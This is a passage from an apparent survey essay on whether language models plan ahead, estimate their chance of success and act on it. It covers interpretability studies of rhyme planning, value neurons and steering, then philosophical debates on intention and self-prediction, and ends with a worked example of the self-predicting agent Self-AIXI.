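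In *Planning or Improvisation?*, Jacopin (2026) tried to reproduce the Haiku result in four open models with up to 2.6 billion parameters. Adding a feature for a new word at the line break had a strong but very brief effect. In one set of tests on Gemma 2 2B, the new word became the first word of the next line in 703 of 720 attempts, but the rhyme at the end of the line didn't change to match it. Jacopin then replaced all the activity at the line break with activity from a poem that differed only in its rhyme word. The rhyme changed in 11 of 1,260 lines, compared with 4 without the replacement. These results are good evidence against a Haiku-style plan at the line break in Gemma 2 2B, but they don't rule one out in larger models.

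### Forecast, goal or candidate

Even in Haiku, the features alone don't show what the early "rabbit" is. The "green" feature, for example, is active on the word "green" in all sorts of text, so it doesn't specifically mean "the word this line will end with". Its role depends on how the rest of the network uses it.

The rhyme Haiku picks early could be a forecast of the word it will write. Changing the rhyme changes the line, so something in the model must use it, but a forecast of the last word can also shape the words before it. Suppose a poet ends such lines with "rabbit" 60% of the time and "habit" 40%. After "His hunger was", the poet writes "like" half the time on the way to "rabbit" but only 5% of the time on the way to "habit". The best estimate of the probability that "like" comes next is then 0.6 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 0.05 = 0.32. Deleting "rabbit" from the forecast lowers this to 0.05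 and makes "habit" the expected ending, much as happened in Haiku.

Lindsey and colleagues argue that Haiku "is not simply predicting its own future output", because it considers several alternatives and changes its behaviour when researchers favour one. This evidence isn't decisive, because a forecast can also spread probability across several words, and a system that acts on its forecasts will behave differently when someone alters them.

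Replacing the middle of the line with words that suit "habit" would help test whether "rabbit" is a goal or a forecast. A forecast of "rabbit" should weaken, while a goal should make the model try another way to reach the word. Hanna and Ameisen's couplet test comes closest to this. The steered models reached the new rhyme just as often from a line written for the old one, as the goal reading predicts. However, a goal should also have made them shape their own lines towards the new rhyme, and they hadn't done so. The steering also stayed in place throughout, so the new rhyme had no chance to fade.

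Haiku's line about the meadow fits the goal reading better, since the words before "green" prepare for it even though it breaks the rhyme. But a forecaster might write the same line if the intervention had made it predict a "green" ending.

On the third reading, "rabbit" and "habit" are candidates, and the network compares how well each would work. If so, raising the score of "habit" without altering the representation of either word should change the ending. Adding a candidate that doesn't rhyme should usually fail, because it would score badly. But the line ended with the added word 70% of the time, and neither of the added words in the published examples, "green" and "rabbit", rhymes with the first line. Either Haiku doesn't check the word again after the line break, or the researchers added it strongly enough to override the check.

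None of these studies identifies a separate score for each rival rhyme or shows that changing such a score changes the choice. The nearest result comes from Nainani and colleagues' programming tasks, in which the base version of Gemma 2 2B had to write a formula for tetrahedral numbers. The model had features for "2", which belongs in the correct formula, and for a minus sign, which led it to write a wrong one. Suppressing the minus-sign feature made it write the correct formula. The two continuations competed, but the study doesn't establish what decides between them. The strength of each feature could be a score for how good the continuation is or an estimate of how likely it is.

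The Haiku experiments therefore support the claim that the model looks ahead and that this shapes its output. Both the forecast and goal readings can explain this behavior. The experiments give much weaker support to the search description.

### How next-word training leads to look-ahead

A model can represent a word seven tokens away, even though next-word training scores each output only on the next token, partly because knowing where a sentence is going helps to predict its next word. People wrote most of the training text, and a poet often has a rhyme in mind. In the example above, guessing that rhyme improves the prediction of "like". When the model later writes its own verse, it is guessing its own next rhyme, and the guess makes that rhyme more likely.

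Training can also produce features that don't help with the next word at all. Wu, Morris and Levine (2024), in *Do Language Models Plan Ahead for Future Tokens?*, explain how. A transformer applies the same weights at every position, and later positions use the activity at earlier ones through attention. Write ℓ_j for the prediction error at position j and θ_i for the weights as used at position i. Training adjusts the weights according to

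Σ_i Σ_{j ≥ i} ∂ℓ_j/∂θ_i.

The terms with j = i improve each position's own prediction. The terms with j > i change what the model computes at position i to improve its later predictions. Wu and colleagues call this *pre-caching*. Alternatively, the features that help most with the next word may also happen to be useful later, which they call *breadcrumbs*.

To measure the difference, they trained *myopic* models, leaving out every term with j > i. They first used an artificial task in which some answers required adding up the values of a difficult function at ten earlier inputs. A small model could do this well only by calculating the function at each input in advance. In one version of the task, ordinary training reached an error of 0.003 and myopic training reached 1.03, while always answering zero gave 1.26.

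On real text, the difference was small. A 124-million-parameter model with the design of GPT-2, a language model from 2019, had an average error of 3.28 with ordinary training and 3.40 with myopic training. A version that couldn't use earlier positions had an error of 5.33, so the model could get nearly all the benefit of context without pre-caching. The advantage of ordinary training grew with size in models of up to 2.8 billion parameters, which are still small by current standards. *Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors* (2026) extends this work with a method for tracing which parts of the training signal produced a given feature.

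Hanna and Ameisen suggest two reasons why planning appears mainly in larger models. Backward planning is hard to learn because the model must prepare differently for each kind of target, and it learns simpler improvements first. Next-word training also keeps a model's mistakes out of the text it continues from. If the model wrongly predicts "a" before "accountant", the training text still supplies "an". In reinforcement learning, the model continues from its own outputs, including the mistakes, so this training may create more pressure to plan.

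Comparisons of base and tuned models fit this idea, though they don't isolate the effect of reinforcement learning. Maar and colleagues generally found stronger signs of planning in tuned models. In Nainani and colleagues' programming tasks, the tuned version of Gemma 2 2B solved 11 problems by improvising and 13 by planning. The base version solved all 11 of the first group but only 7 of the second. In some of its failures, it still planned, but towards the wrong token. Haiku was also trained further after next-word prediction, so we can't tell from its rhymes alone what next-word training produces. The base models are better evidence of that, and they also showed signs of planning.

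## A reasoning model that registers its chance of success

In models that reason step by step, researchers have found an estimate of whether the current attempt will succeed. This is closer to a score than anything in the rhyme experiments, which found no separate score for each candidate word. Researchers can read the estimate from a model's internal activity, sometimes before the model has written anything. It is much less clear whether the model uses the estimate to decide what to write next.

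### Models that judge their own answers

In *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, an early test from Anthropic, Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022) had models of up to 52 billion parameters answer questions on trivia, arithmetic and programming. They then showed each model one of its own answers and asked whether it was true. The probability the model assigned to "true" separated right answers from wrong ones, and larger models did this better. The judgements also improved when the prompt listed several other answers the model had given to the same question.

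Researchers also trained models to estimate, before answering, the probability that they would get a question right. If a right answer earns a reward of 1 and a wrong one earns 0, this probability is the question's value in the reinforcement-learning sense. Models trained on trivia could predict to some extent which arithmetic and programming questions they would get right, but their probabilities for those questions were poorly calibrated. Two models of similar ability but with different training text each predicted their own successes somewhat better than the other's, which suggests that the estimate doesn't only measure how hard a question is for anyone.

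In both experiments, the researchers either asked the model for an estimate or trained it to give one, so the results don't show that a model makes such an estimate when it is only answering a question.

### Reading expected success from a few neurons

Xu and colleagues looked for the estimate in models that were just solving problems. They defined the value at any point in an answer as the chance that the model will reach a correct result if it continues from there. They trained a two-layer probe to read this value from the activity of one layer of the model.

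The probe learned by *temporal-difference learning*, which compares each estimate with the next and the last estimate with the actual result. Suppose the probe's estimates during an answer are 0.5, 0.6 and 0.9, and the answer is correct, which counts as 1. The differences are then 0.1, 0.3 and 0.1. Training reduces the squares of these differences. Only the last difference uses the actual result, and the others gradually carry that information back to earlier tokens. Xu and colleagues preferred this method because a probe fitted directly to the final result could rely on fixed features of the question.

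A *neuron* here is one of the numbers that make up a layer's activity. The researchers ranked the neurons by the total size of the weights connecting each one to the probe, then disconnected the lowest-ranked. With only 1% of the neurons left, about 36 in a layer of their 7-billion-parameter model, the probe predicted success about as well as it did with all of them. They call these remaining neurons *value neurons*.

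So few neurons can be enough because the probe predicts a yes-or-no outcome. Everything the activity reveals about that outcome fits into one number, which compares how likely the activity would be before a success and before a failure. This doesn't explain why a network would keep that number in a few neurons instead of spreading it over all of them. Xu and colleagues cite the hypothesis that networks develop dedicated neurons for information they use often, but as motivation, not proof. The other neurons may also carry the estimate, in which case a random 1% might predict success fairly well too.

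The predictions are only modestly accurate. The usual measure is the *AUC*, the chance that a problem the model solves gets a higher estimate than one it fails, so guessing scores 0.5. Before the models wrote anything, value neurons had an average AUC of 0.67 across four models and two benchmarks, using whichever level of pruning worked best. The models' stated confidence scored only 0.52, but the length of the question alone scored 0.62, and for the smallest model it did better than the neurons on both benchmarks. Much of the early estimate may therefore reflect simple features of the question. At the end of an answer, the AUC was mostly above 0.8 on another mathematics benchmark, though by then the written reasoning offers many more clues.

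### Removing the neurons

Xu and colleagues tested whether a model needs its value neurons by setting the top 1% in one layer to zero while the model solved problems from MATH500, a set of 500 mathematics questions. The model normally solved 75.2% of them. The table shows its accuracy after removing value neurons, random neurons, neurons that a similar probe used to predict the next token, and neurons ranked as important by Wanda, a standard method for shrinking networks.

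| Layer | Value neurons (%) | Random (%) | Next-token (%) | Wanda (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 37.0 | 77.0 | 76.4 | 74.8 |
| 3 | 13.6 | 73.4 | 76.8 | 48.2 |
| 4 | 29.4 | 73.8 | 77.4 | 67.0 |
| 5 | 1.2 | 74.4 | 75.2 | 73.4 |

These effects are very large for so few neurons, and they seem to be specific to reasoning. Removing the value neurons in layer 2 lowered accuracy on school-level word problems from 93.0% to 52.8% but changed accuracy on two tests of factual recall by less than 4 points.

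However, reasoning problems need long answers and factual questions need short ones, so general damage could produce the same pattern. Suppose the removal gives every token a 0.1% chance of ruining the answer. A 10-token answer would be unaffected 99% of the time, but a 500-token answer only 61% of the time.

The way the neurons were chosen is also a problem. A few neurons in a transformer often have far larger activations than the rest, and setting one of them to zero can disrupt later layers regardless of what it represents. Xu and colleagues tested four groups of neurons or weights that earlier papers had singled out for similar reasons. Removing the most damaging group lowered accuracy on MATH500 to 65.8%, compared with 37.0% for value neurons. But they ran these tests only in layer 2, and the largest drops were in layers 3 and 5. They still list overlap with large activations as a possible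 confound, and they don't know whether a probe trained on different answers would pick the same neurons. They describe the interventions as causal evidence in the abstract but more cautiously call them preliminary in the main text.

A better control would remove other neurons with equally large activations. Replacing each value neuron's activation with its average, instead of zero, would also help, because it would delete the information about the current problem without pushing the network into such an unusual state.

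### Surprise at each step

A value estimate should change when a reasoning step goes unexpectedly well or badly. To measure how surprising each step was, Xu and colleagues divided answers into paragraphs and had the model finish the answer several times from the end of each one. If 30% of the completions were correct before a paragraph and 80% after it, the paragraph's surprise was about +0.5. They trained a second probe to predict this number and again found that a small share of the neurons was enough. They called these *dopamine neurons*, after the brain cells that respond to unexpected rewards.

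In the researchers' examples, one such neuron peaks when the model finds a key step and dips when it makes a mistake. The overall relationship is weaker than these examples suggest. The correlation between predicted and measured surprise averaged just 0.28 across layers, even though the researchers kept only paragraphs with a surprise of more than 0.3 in either direction. Demircan, Saanum and colleagues (2025) had already reported signs of temporal difference learning in Llama 3 70B when it had to solve reinforcement-learning problems from examples in its input, in *Sparse Autoencoders Reveal Temporal Difference Learning in Large Language Models*.

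Removing the top 20% of value neurons in earlier layers also changed when a dopamine neuron peaked, while removing 20% at random did not. Xu and colleagues take this as evidence of a connected "reward subsystem", but the evidence is weak. Removing only 1% of the value neurons in some layers had already ruined the model's reasoning, and we expect such damage to disturb many other neurons too.

The surprise estimates are still useful. In one experiment, a model wrote four candidates for each paragraph, and a program kept the one that a chosen method scored highest. The table gives accuracy on MATH500, averaged over three models.

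| How the program picked each paragraph | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| Probe on dopamine neurons | 72.3 |
| The model's own probability that the candidate is correct | 67.3 |
| At random | 66.1 |
| Implicit reward | 63.5 |

Picking by implicit reward was worse than picking at random, which fits the earlier finding that implicit rewards partly track wording. The probe did better, so the activity contains information about which steps are good. But an outside program compared the candidates, as in Leela's search, so the result doesn't show whether the model would use that information by itself.

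### A critic made from the model's own activity

Engineers can also use the estimate in training. Reinforcement learning works better when it compares each reward with the expected reward. If a model had an 80% chance of solving a problem, a correct answer has an advantage of +0.2 and a wrong one −0.8. One common method gets the expected reward from a *critic*, a second network as large as the model, which roughly doubles the compute needed for training. Another has the model answer the same problem many times and averages the rewards, which leaves less compute for other problems.

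*Your Language Model is Its Own Critic* (Choi, Ahn and colleagues, 2026) replaces both with a linear probe. The probe's inputs are the model's activity at the end of the question and at the end of its reasoning, and measures of the model's uncertainty about each token. The model answers every problem twice, and the probe uses the activity from one answer to predict the expected reward for the other, because a prediction that depends on the answer it is compared with would bias training. In a test on mathematics, the full method averaged 50.1%, while a version that predicted each answer's reward from that same answer's activity averaged 40.7%. PPO, a standard method with a full-size critic, averaged 49.3%.

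They also trained two models on problems from six fields and tested them on 17 benchmarks. Qwen3-4B averaged 58.1 with the probe and 56.8 with DAPO, a leading method that averages eight answers per problem. OLMo-3-7B averaged 49.9 with the probe and 48.0 with DAPO. The gains are small but appear in both models. The probe also stayed accurate as the model changed throughout training.

A linear probe can only add up weighted inputs, so its success is good evidence that the activity contains an accessible estimate of value. But the title's claim that the model is its own critic is true only during training, when the probe affects how engineers update the weights. The model doesn't use the probe when writing an answer.

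### From an estimate to a choice

These results bear on three different claims: that researchers can decode a model's chance of success, that the model needs certain neurons to reason, and that it picks its next step because of the estimate. Evidence from several methods and many models supports the first. The removal experiments give some support to the second, but large activations could explain part of their effect. Neither kind of evidence establishes the third, because a network can compute an estimate without acting on it. Leela's value output, for example, often ranks a better move above the one the network picks.

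Jiang, Kauvar and Lindsey (2026) come closest to testing this in *The Value Axis*. They gave Qwen3-8B conversations in which a player has to rewrite paragraphs to meet a hidden rule, such as "include a dash", and is told only whether each attempt succeeded. For paragraphs written after the player had discovered the rule, they took the model's average activity after the point where the paragraph met the rule and subtracted the average before it. They call the resulting direction the *value axis*.

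This direction also tracked confidence on competition mathematics, where activity along it was lower in answers where the model backtracked and dropped sharply just before the model wrote a phrase such as "Wait". Steering the model towards low value made it backtrack more often and say more often that its answer would be wrong. Steering towards high value had the opposite effects, and on programming tasks it made the model write fewer explanatory comments.

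Changing the internal quantity changes whether the model continues or turns back. This is causal evidence, but it has a simpler explanation than the model comparing options. The direction may make the model write in a confident style, and confident writers rarely write "Wait". That would fit the description of the model as a predictor, because a good predictor of human text needs to represent how confident the writer is.

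Two other results suggest that the axis isn't purely an estimate of success. Jiang and colleagues trained copies of the model to prefer a particular word, such as "grapefruit", and that word then tended to score higher on the axis. When told to use the preferred word in variable names, these models explained their code less, although a variable's name doesn't affect whether the code works. Also, when a prompt listed several options, raising the value of one option in the prompt didn't make the model pick it more often. Jiang and colleagues conclude that the axis reflects the model's confidence in its current course, not how desirable an option is.

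The evidence is stronger that confidence affects a simpler choice, whether to answer at all. In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026) first gave GPT-4o four-option questions and recorded how confident it was. They then repeated the questions with a fifth option, not to answer. The earlier confidence was a much better predictor of whether the model would decline than the difficulty of the question. At a confidence of about 77%, the model was equally likely to answer or decline. In another test, they told models to rate their confidence silently and to answer only if it was above a given threshold. Both the threshold and the earlier confidence affected whether the models answered.

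They also steered Gemma 3 27B, and the share of questions it declined fell from 66.5% with the strongest push towards low confidence to 7.0% with the strongest push towards high confidence. However, they had derived the direction from cases where the probability of the best answer was either far above or only slightly above the probability of declining, so adding it may simply push the output towards answering. The GPT-4o result avoids this problem because the researchers measured confidence before giving the model the option to decline, but it is only a correlation.

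*Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models* (Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence that a model scores options and acts on the scores. The researchers had Gemma 3 27B choose between pairs of tasks, estimated from its choices how much it favoured each task, and trained a probe to predict these estimates. They then added the probe's direction to the model's activity on one task's text and subtracted it on the other's. Depending on which task got the addition, the model chose the first task about 1% or 99% of the time, while random directions of the same size had no effect.

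This fits the evaluator description well, but the scores reflect which task the model favours, not its chance of success. They also depend on the character the model is playing. When a prompt made the model play an evil character, the same probe gave harmful tasks higher scores than harmless ones. The scores could therefore be part of how the model predicts what that character would choose, in which case both the predictor and evaluator descriptions would be correct.

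To test whether expected success guides reasoning, researchers would need a point where the model can either continue with one method or switch to another. Suppose that completions sampled from this point are correct 30% of the time if the model continues and 60% if it switches, and that it usually switches. Raising its internal estimate for the current method above its estimate for the alternative should make it continue. Raising both by the same amount should have no effect, because a policy based on Q-values depends only on the differences between them. If the researchers had instead found a direction for confident writing, raising it would reduce switching however good the alternative was. This experiment requires an estimate for a method the model hasn't started, and none of these studies has located one.

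### Search in written reasoning

A reasoning model can also search by writing. It proposes a method, checks the result and goes back if the check fails, so the candidates and comparisons that the search description requires may appear in the text. The search takes many passes through the network, and each pass can use the text from earlier ones. A model that only picks one token at a time can therefore carry out a search that would not fit into a single pass.

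Jiang and colleagues counted phrases such as "Wait" and "Actually", which gives only a rough idea of how often this happens. A model may write "Wait" and then confirm what it already had, or it may change its method without writing any such phrase. A count of real searches would include only cases where the model had at least two candidates and dropped one after a check.

Some of what backtracking relies on seems to exist before reinforcement learning. *Reinforcement Learning in Language Models Recruits a Shared Functional Welfare Axis* (2026) describes models trained with rewards and punishments in a maze designed to have no good or bad associations. It reports that this training drew on an estimate the base model already represented, of how well things are going relative to the model's goals. Jiang and colleagues report that steering along the direction that represents this estimate also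 affects backtracking and stated confidence on unrelated tasks.

The results of Xu and colleagues are consistent with this. They compared the top 1% of value neurons in a base model and in a version trained with rewards for correct answers. The overlap they report implies that the two sets share about 44% of their neurons, whereas random sets would share about 1%. Large activations that both models inherited could account for some of the overlap. Neither study measures how much training increases backtracking, so the representation may predate the reward training even if the model only learned to act on it during that training.

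It is also uncertain whether the written checks decide the answer. The reading on the value axis drops before the model writes "Wait", so the written doubt may partly reflect an earlier change inside the network. Written checks may also be poor guides to whether an answer is correct. In the experiment with four candidate paragraphs, picking the one that the model judged most likely to be correct was only about one point better than picking at random. Those models were fairly small and gave a single probability instead of working through a check, so a strong reasoning model could do much better.

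Researchers could test this by taking a chain of reasoning in which a check finds a mistake, rewriting the check so that it approves the faulty step, and letting the model continue. If the model then gives the faulty answer, the original correction depended on the written check. If it still corrects the mistake, the correction must come from either a later check or an evaluation that the model never wrote down.

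## The shopping list and the detective

In several of these networks, researchers found an internal state that preceded and influenced an output, such as Haiku's early "rabbit", but couldn't tell whether it was a forecast or a goal. Philosophers have long had the same difficulty with people. Someone who says "I'm going to miss the party" may be making a prediction or announcing a decision.

### Two identical lists

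In *Intention* (1957), the philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe describes a man who goes round a shop with a shopping list while a detective follows him and writes down what he buys. If both do their jobs well, the two lists are identical. But suppose both lists include butter and the basket contains margarine. The shopper bought the wrong thing, so he should swap the margarine for butter. It would be absurd for him to change "butter" to "margarine" on his list instead, but the detective should make that change on his.

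We can tell the two kinds of list apart by asking which needs correcting when a representation and the world disagree. For a belief or forecast it is the representation, and for an intention it is the world. Philosophers later called this difference *direction of fit*. It doesn't depend on whether the list or the shopping comes first. The detective could write his list in advance from what he knows of the man's habits, and it would still be wrong about the margarine.

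Anscombe also looks at how people answer the question "Why?". The Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intention* entry explains that if this question applies to what people say they will do, they are expressing an intention and not merely making a prediction. Someone who says "I'm going to be sick" can give evidence for it but usually has no purpose in being sick, while someone who says "I'm going for a walk" can normally say what the walk is for.

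Direction of fit has complications. Carrying out an intention takes more than the world coming to match it. If a man intends to raise his arm and someone else pulls it up with a rope, the arm goes up but he hasn't carried out his intention. A failed intention and a false forecast also look alike from outside, since in both cases the world doesn't match what was represented. Frost (2012) rejects the picture of two mirror-image directions because it hides differences between thinking about the world and acting on it, and prefers Anscombe's contrast between mistakes in judgement and mistakes in performance.

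### Intentions as beliefs that make themselves true

The philosopher David Velleman's theory of intention blurs the contrast. It starts from the idea that people want to know what they are doing, and so tend to do what they expect to do.

Suppose Anna can walk to work or take the bus, and she comes to expect that she will walk. If she took the bus now, she would be doing something she hadn't expected, so her wish to know what she is doing gives her a motive to walk. She walks, and her expectation comes true partly because she had it. If she had expected to take the bus, she would have taken it. Velleman concludes that an intention is a self-fulfilling expectation of this kind. *A case for LLMs as Self-predictors* makes much the same claim about the actions of language models.

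Most beliefs should follow the existing evidence, but Anna's needn't, because whichever expectation she adopts will create the evidence for it. Velleman calls this *epistemic freedom*. It would explain how people know what they are about to do without studying their own habits. Antill notes that philosophers have used self-fulfilling beliefs as counterexamples to the widely held view that nobody can believe something at will.

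However, if either expectation would be justified once Anna had it, evidence can't determine which one she adopts. The decision theorist James Joyce (2002), in *Levi on Causal Decision Theory and the Possibility of Predicting One's Own Actions*, accepts Velleman's idea and uses preferences to explain which expectation she adopts. In Joyce's model, Anna becomes more confident that she will decide to walk as she comes to see walking as the better option. The theory therefore still needs her to evaluate the options before she makes the prediction, and that evaluation determines what she predicts.

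One objection is that people intend to do things they expect to fail at. For example, a runner who has entered the lottery for a marathon might have a 30% chance of getting a place and, if she gets one, an 80% chance of finishing. She trains every day and fully intends to finish the race, but she puts her chance at 24%. If her intention were a belief that she would finish, she would believe both that she will finish and that she probably won't.

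A defender can reply that she intends only to try, and that she expects to try. Joyce's model avoids the problem in a similar way, because it covers only acts that people regard as under their control. But this reply changes what counts as success. If she tries and fails, her expectation that she would try was accurate, and there is nothing to correct. Yet she may enter again next year because she still hasn't done what she set out to do. Anscombe's criterion explains this better, since what happened in the race didn't match her intention.

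People can also predict their own actions without intending them. *Prediction and Decision* (2026) describes a hypothetical volunteer whose thoughts and behaviour neuroscientists can control through an implanted chip. The neuroscientists say they plan to send the volunteer for a walk at lunchtime. The volunteer believes them and predicts going for a walk, but hasn't decided to go. Someone who decides to go for a walk also expects to go, but bases that expectation on their reasons for going, rather than on evidence about the neuroscientists as the volunteer does.

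Velleman's defenders can answer that the chip makes this prediction true, so it isn't self-fulfilling. A harder case for them is an insomniac who is sure that she will lie awake, and then does because she is worrying about it. Her belief makes itself true, but she doesn't intend to stay awake. Velleman could exclude her by requiring the belief to work through the wish to know what one is doing. But then a belief needs more than making itself true to be an intention, and the theory depends heavily on that wish. The criterion handles the insomniac easily, because if she falls asleep after all, she was wrong about the night and has no reason to wake herself up.

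### Whether someone deciding can also predict

If intentions are predictions, people who are still deciding must be able to predict what they will do. Several decision theorists deny this, and Isaac Levi's slogan for their view is that deliberation crowds out prediction. *Does Practical Deliberation Crowd Out Self-Prediction?* (Rabinowicz, 2002) distinguishes two versions. The weak thesis is that people who are choosing don't give any of their options a probability of 0 or 1, and the strong thesis is that they give their options no probabilities at all.

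The strong thesis rules out only predicting your own choice while you are making it. Other people may predict that choice, and you may predict your own later choices. Spohn (1977), in *Where Luce and Krantz Do Really Generalize Savage's Decision Model*, considers the remark that he is very unlikely to wear shorts outdoors next winter. He takes it to mean that he is unlikely to face a situation in which shorts would be the best choice. The remark is out of place once he has to decide whether to put them on.

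Spohn first argues that the probabilities people assign to their own acts have no role in choosing. To evaluate an option, a decision maker multiplies the utility of each possible outcome by its probability given that option, and adds the results. The probability of choosing the option doesn't appear in this sum. Some theories use it to define the probability of an outcome given an act, but Rabinowicz points out that people could have these conditional probabilities without having probabilities for the acts themselves.

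So Spohn's premise is defensible, but it doesn't follow that the probabilities don't exist. In *Deliberation Welcomes Prediction*, Hájek (2016) borrows a counterexample from Edward Elliott. In the standard theory, people's preferences about events outside their control don't affect their choices either, yet people clearly have them. Joyce adds that beliefs about one's own decisions help explain what causes an action, even though they don't justify it.

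Banning these probabilities also has a cost, because the ban spreads to other events. Suppose Anna has a 10% chance of being late if she takes the bus and a 50% chance if she walks. If she also puts her overall chance of being late at 30%, then

P(bus) = (0.3 − 0.5) / (0.1 − 0.5) = 0.5.

She has now given her own choice a probability without meaning to. Spohn himself derives and accepts the consequence that people who are deciding can't have an overall probability for anything that depends on what they decide. Hájek considers this a serious drawback. In his example, he is choosing between holidays in Italy and Iraq, and believes his wife will worry only if he goes to Iraq. On Spohn's account, he couldn't have any view of how likely she is to worry while he is deciding.

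### Betting on one's own choice

Spohn's second argument is about bets. Decision theorists often measure a probability by the bets someone would accept. If a bet pays 200 when it rains, and someone would be equally willing to buy or sell it for 90, that person's *betting rate* for rain is 90/200, or 0.45.

Now suppose staying in is worth 10 to Anna and going out is worth 12, and someone offers her two bets that she will stay in. The first costs 9 and pays 10. Winning it would raise the value of staying in to only 11, which is still less than going out, so she refuses. The second costs 90 and pays 100. Winning it would raise the value of staying in to 20, so she accepts and stays in. Both bets cost 90% of their payout, so someone who was 95% sure of rain would accept both if they were bets on rain. Anna's answer depends only on how much she would gain.

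So she has no betting rate for staying in. Rabinowicz points out that this step assumes she is certain she will choose the better option, and that it works given that assumption. The bets show what it would take to change her mind, not how likely she is to stay in. Spohn also needs the premise that someone without a betting rate has no probability, which his critics dispute.

Hájek is very confident that he will fall asleep tonight. If a bet paid him a million dollars for falling asleep, he might lie awake at five in the morning trying to win it. The bet would change the probability it was supposed to measure, but he had a probability before anyone offered the bet. Rabinowicz similarly concludes that the connection between probabilities and betting rates is looser than it seems. According to Joyce, such probabilities exist but are hard to measure. These replies are convincing unless "probability"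 means the betting rate. *Ramsey and Joyce on Deliberation and Prediction* (Liu and Price, 2019) shows that Spohn's conclusion holds in the theory of Frank Ramsey, who defined degrees of belief by people's choices among gambles.

Levi (2007), in *Deliberation Does Crowd Out Prediction*, uses bets differently. Suppose Anna, who prefers going out, can buy a bet that pays 10 if she goes out. At a price of 9.99, her best choice is to buy the bet and go out, which is worth 12.01. She gains at any price below 10, so her betting rate for going out is 1. If her betting rate is her probability, she is certain that she will go out. Levi also holds that people have an option only if they consider it a serious possibility that they will take it, so staying in is no longer an option for Anna. The same reasoning removes every inferior option from every choice, which would leave the principles of rational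 choice with nothing to rule out. Levi finds this unacceptable, so he gives up the probabilities people assign to their own choices.

Rabinowicz objects that Anna may be willing to buy the bet and go out, yet not be willing to buy the bet on its own. If she had any doubt that she would then go out, she wouldn't pay 9.99 to win 10. Levi replies that she can't have this doubt if buying the bet and going out is a single option under her control, and that if the bet is on its own, she isn't deliberating. This answers Rabinowicz but limits the argument to people who have no doubt that they will carry out their choice.

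Hájek raises two further problems. First, people can be sure they will choose the best option before they know which one it is, and they deliberate to find out. Levi's example skips this stage because it starts with someone who already knows which option she prefers. An ideally rational agent might know immediately, but Hájek remarks that such an agent wouldn't need to deliberate. Second, an option can be "available" in the ordinary sense even to someone who is certain she won't choose it. A diner may be certain that she won't drink a shot of petrol and still be able to drink it.

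Levi's conclusion is also weaker than the slogan. He concedes that people can coherently assign probabilities to their own options while deliberating, and denies only that they can use those probabilities to calculate expected values. He calls such probabilities a "useless epiphenomenon". Joyce, supposedly his opponent, also calls them a kind of epiphenomenon and agrees that "I will probably do this, so I should" is always bad reasoning.

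### Two ways to answer one question

Liu and Price (2019), in *Heart of DARCness*, think much of the dispute is about words, and they look for what both sides accept. They imagine a guest whose landlady asks whether he will have toast and whether he expects to order toast today. He answers the first question by thinking about toast. The second seems to call for evidence about himself, but since the order is up to him, he can only answer it by answering the first. If she asks whether he expects to order toast tomorrow, he can forecast from his habits. Liu and Price take this contrast from Richard Moran, who argues that people normally learn what they will do by deciding what to do.

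This fits Joyce and Levi well. Joyce accepts that people who are deciding may ignore evidence about what they are likely to do. Joyce calls a gradually strengthening intention a belief and Levi doesn't, but they describe nearly the same process. This fits Hájek less well, because he argues that people who are deciding have more evidence about their choice than onlookers do, including their own past choices and any slight inclination they notice in themselves. A guest who ordered toast on six of the last seven mornings still knows this when the landlady asks, and it is evidence that he will order toast again, though it may not be a reason to.

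The American philosopher Brian Skyrms gives these probabilities a larger role in a model that Hájek uses against Spohn. Suppose a diner values red wine at 12 and white at 10, and starts by giving each a probability of 0.5. The average value, weighted by these probabilities, is 11. The model raises the probability of any option worth more than the average, so red goes up and white goes down. When red reaches 0.8, the average is 11.6, which is still below red's value, so red's probability keeps rising. Once she is practically certain of red, she has decided. An option therefore gains probability when its advantage is positive, in the same sense of "advantage" as for a policy. The final probability correctly predicts what she will do, and she reached it by comparing how good the options are.

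### A mismatch and a correction

We can apply Anscombe's criterion only when the list and the basket disagree. When a room is at 20 degrees, a thermometer and a thermostat set to 20 show the same number. If the room cools to 17, the thermometer's reading falls, but the thermostat's setting stays at 20 and the heating comes on. To apply the criterion to any system, we need a mismatch like this one, and we need to know what changes as a result.

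It must also be possible to correct either the list or the basket. A shopper who crosses out "butter" because the shop has none left isn't treating his list as a record, since he can't make the basket match it. Anscombe asks whether the mistake is in the list or the basket, but an observer sees only which one changes, and that may not show where the mistake is if someone gives up or gets distracted.

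Self-fulfilling expectations are especially hard to test because they usually prevent the mismatch, so something else has to produce it. Suppose Anna expects to walk to work but absent-mindedly gets on the bus, and notices at the next stop. She can conclude that she was wrong about this morning and stay in her seat, or she can get off and walk.

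## Formal agents that predict their own actions

Researchers need probes and interventions to find out whether a state inside a trained network is a forecast or a plan. Theorists have also defined agents that rely heavily on predictions of their own behaviour to choose actions. We can check these agents' written definitions directly to see whether any part still computes how good the options are.

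### An agent that learns to expect good choices

Marcus Hutter proposed AIXI in 2000 as a theoretical model of an ideal agent. AIXI treats every computable environment as a hypothesis, gives simpler ones more weight, and updates the weights by Bayes' rule as observations and rewards arrive. Before choosing each action, it works out the best action for every situation that could arise later. No computer could run AIXI, but theorists use it as a standard of comparison.

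Catt, Grau Moya and colleagues (2023), in *Self-Predictive Universal AI*, define a variant, Self-AIXI, that predicts its later actions instead of planning them. It has a second set of hypotheses, about which policy it is following, and updates their weights each time it acts. Write h for the history so far, ν for an environment, π for a policy, and w and ω for their current weights. The value of an action a is

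Q(h,a) = Σ_π ω(π|h) Σ_ν w(ν|h) Q_ν^π(h,a),

where the last term is the Q-value of a in environment ν if the agent then follows policy π. Self-AIXI takes the action with the highest Q(h,a). AIXI's rule is nearly the same, but its Q-values assume the best possible later actions, while Self-AIXI's assume the actions it predicts.

For example, suppose a door on the left leads to a reward of 0.7, and a door on the right leads to a room with two open boxes, one holding a reward of 1 and the other empty. AIXI goes right, because it will take the full box. Self-AIXI first has to predict which box it will take. If it gives a weight of 0.2 to the hypothesis that it always takes the better option and 0.8 to the hypothesis that it picks at random, its predicted chance of taking the full box is 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.6. Its expected reward from going right is therefore 0.6, which is less than 0.7, so it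 goes left.

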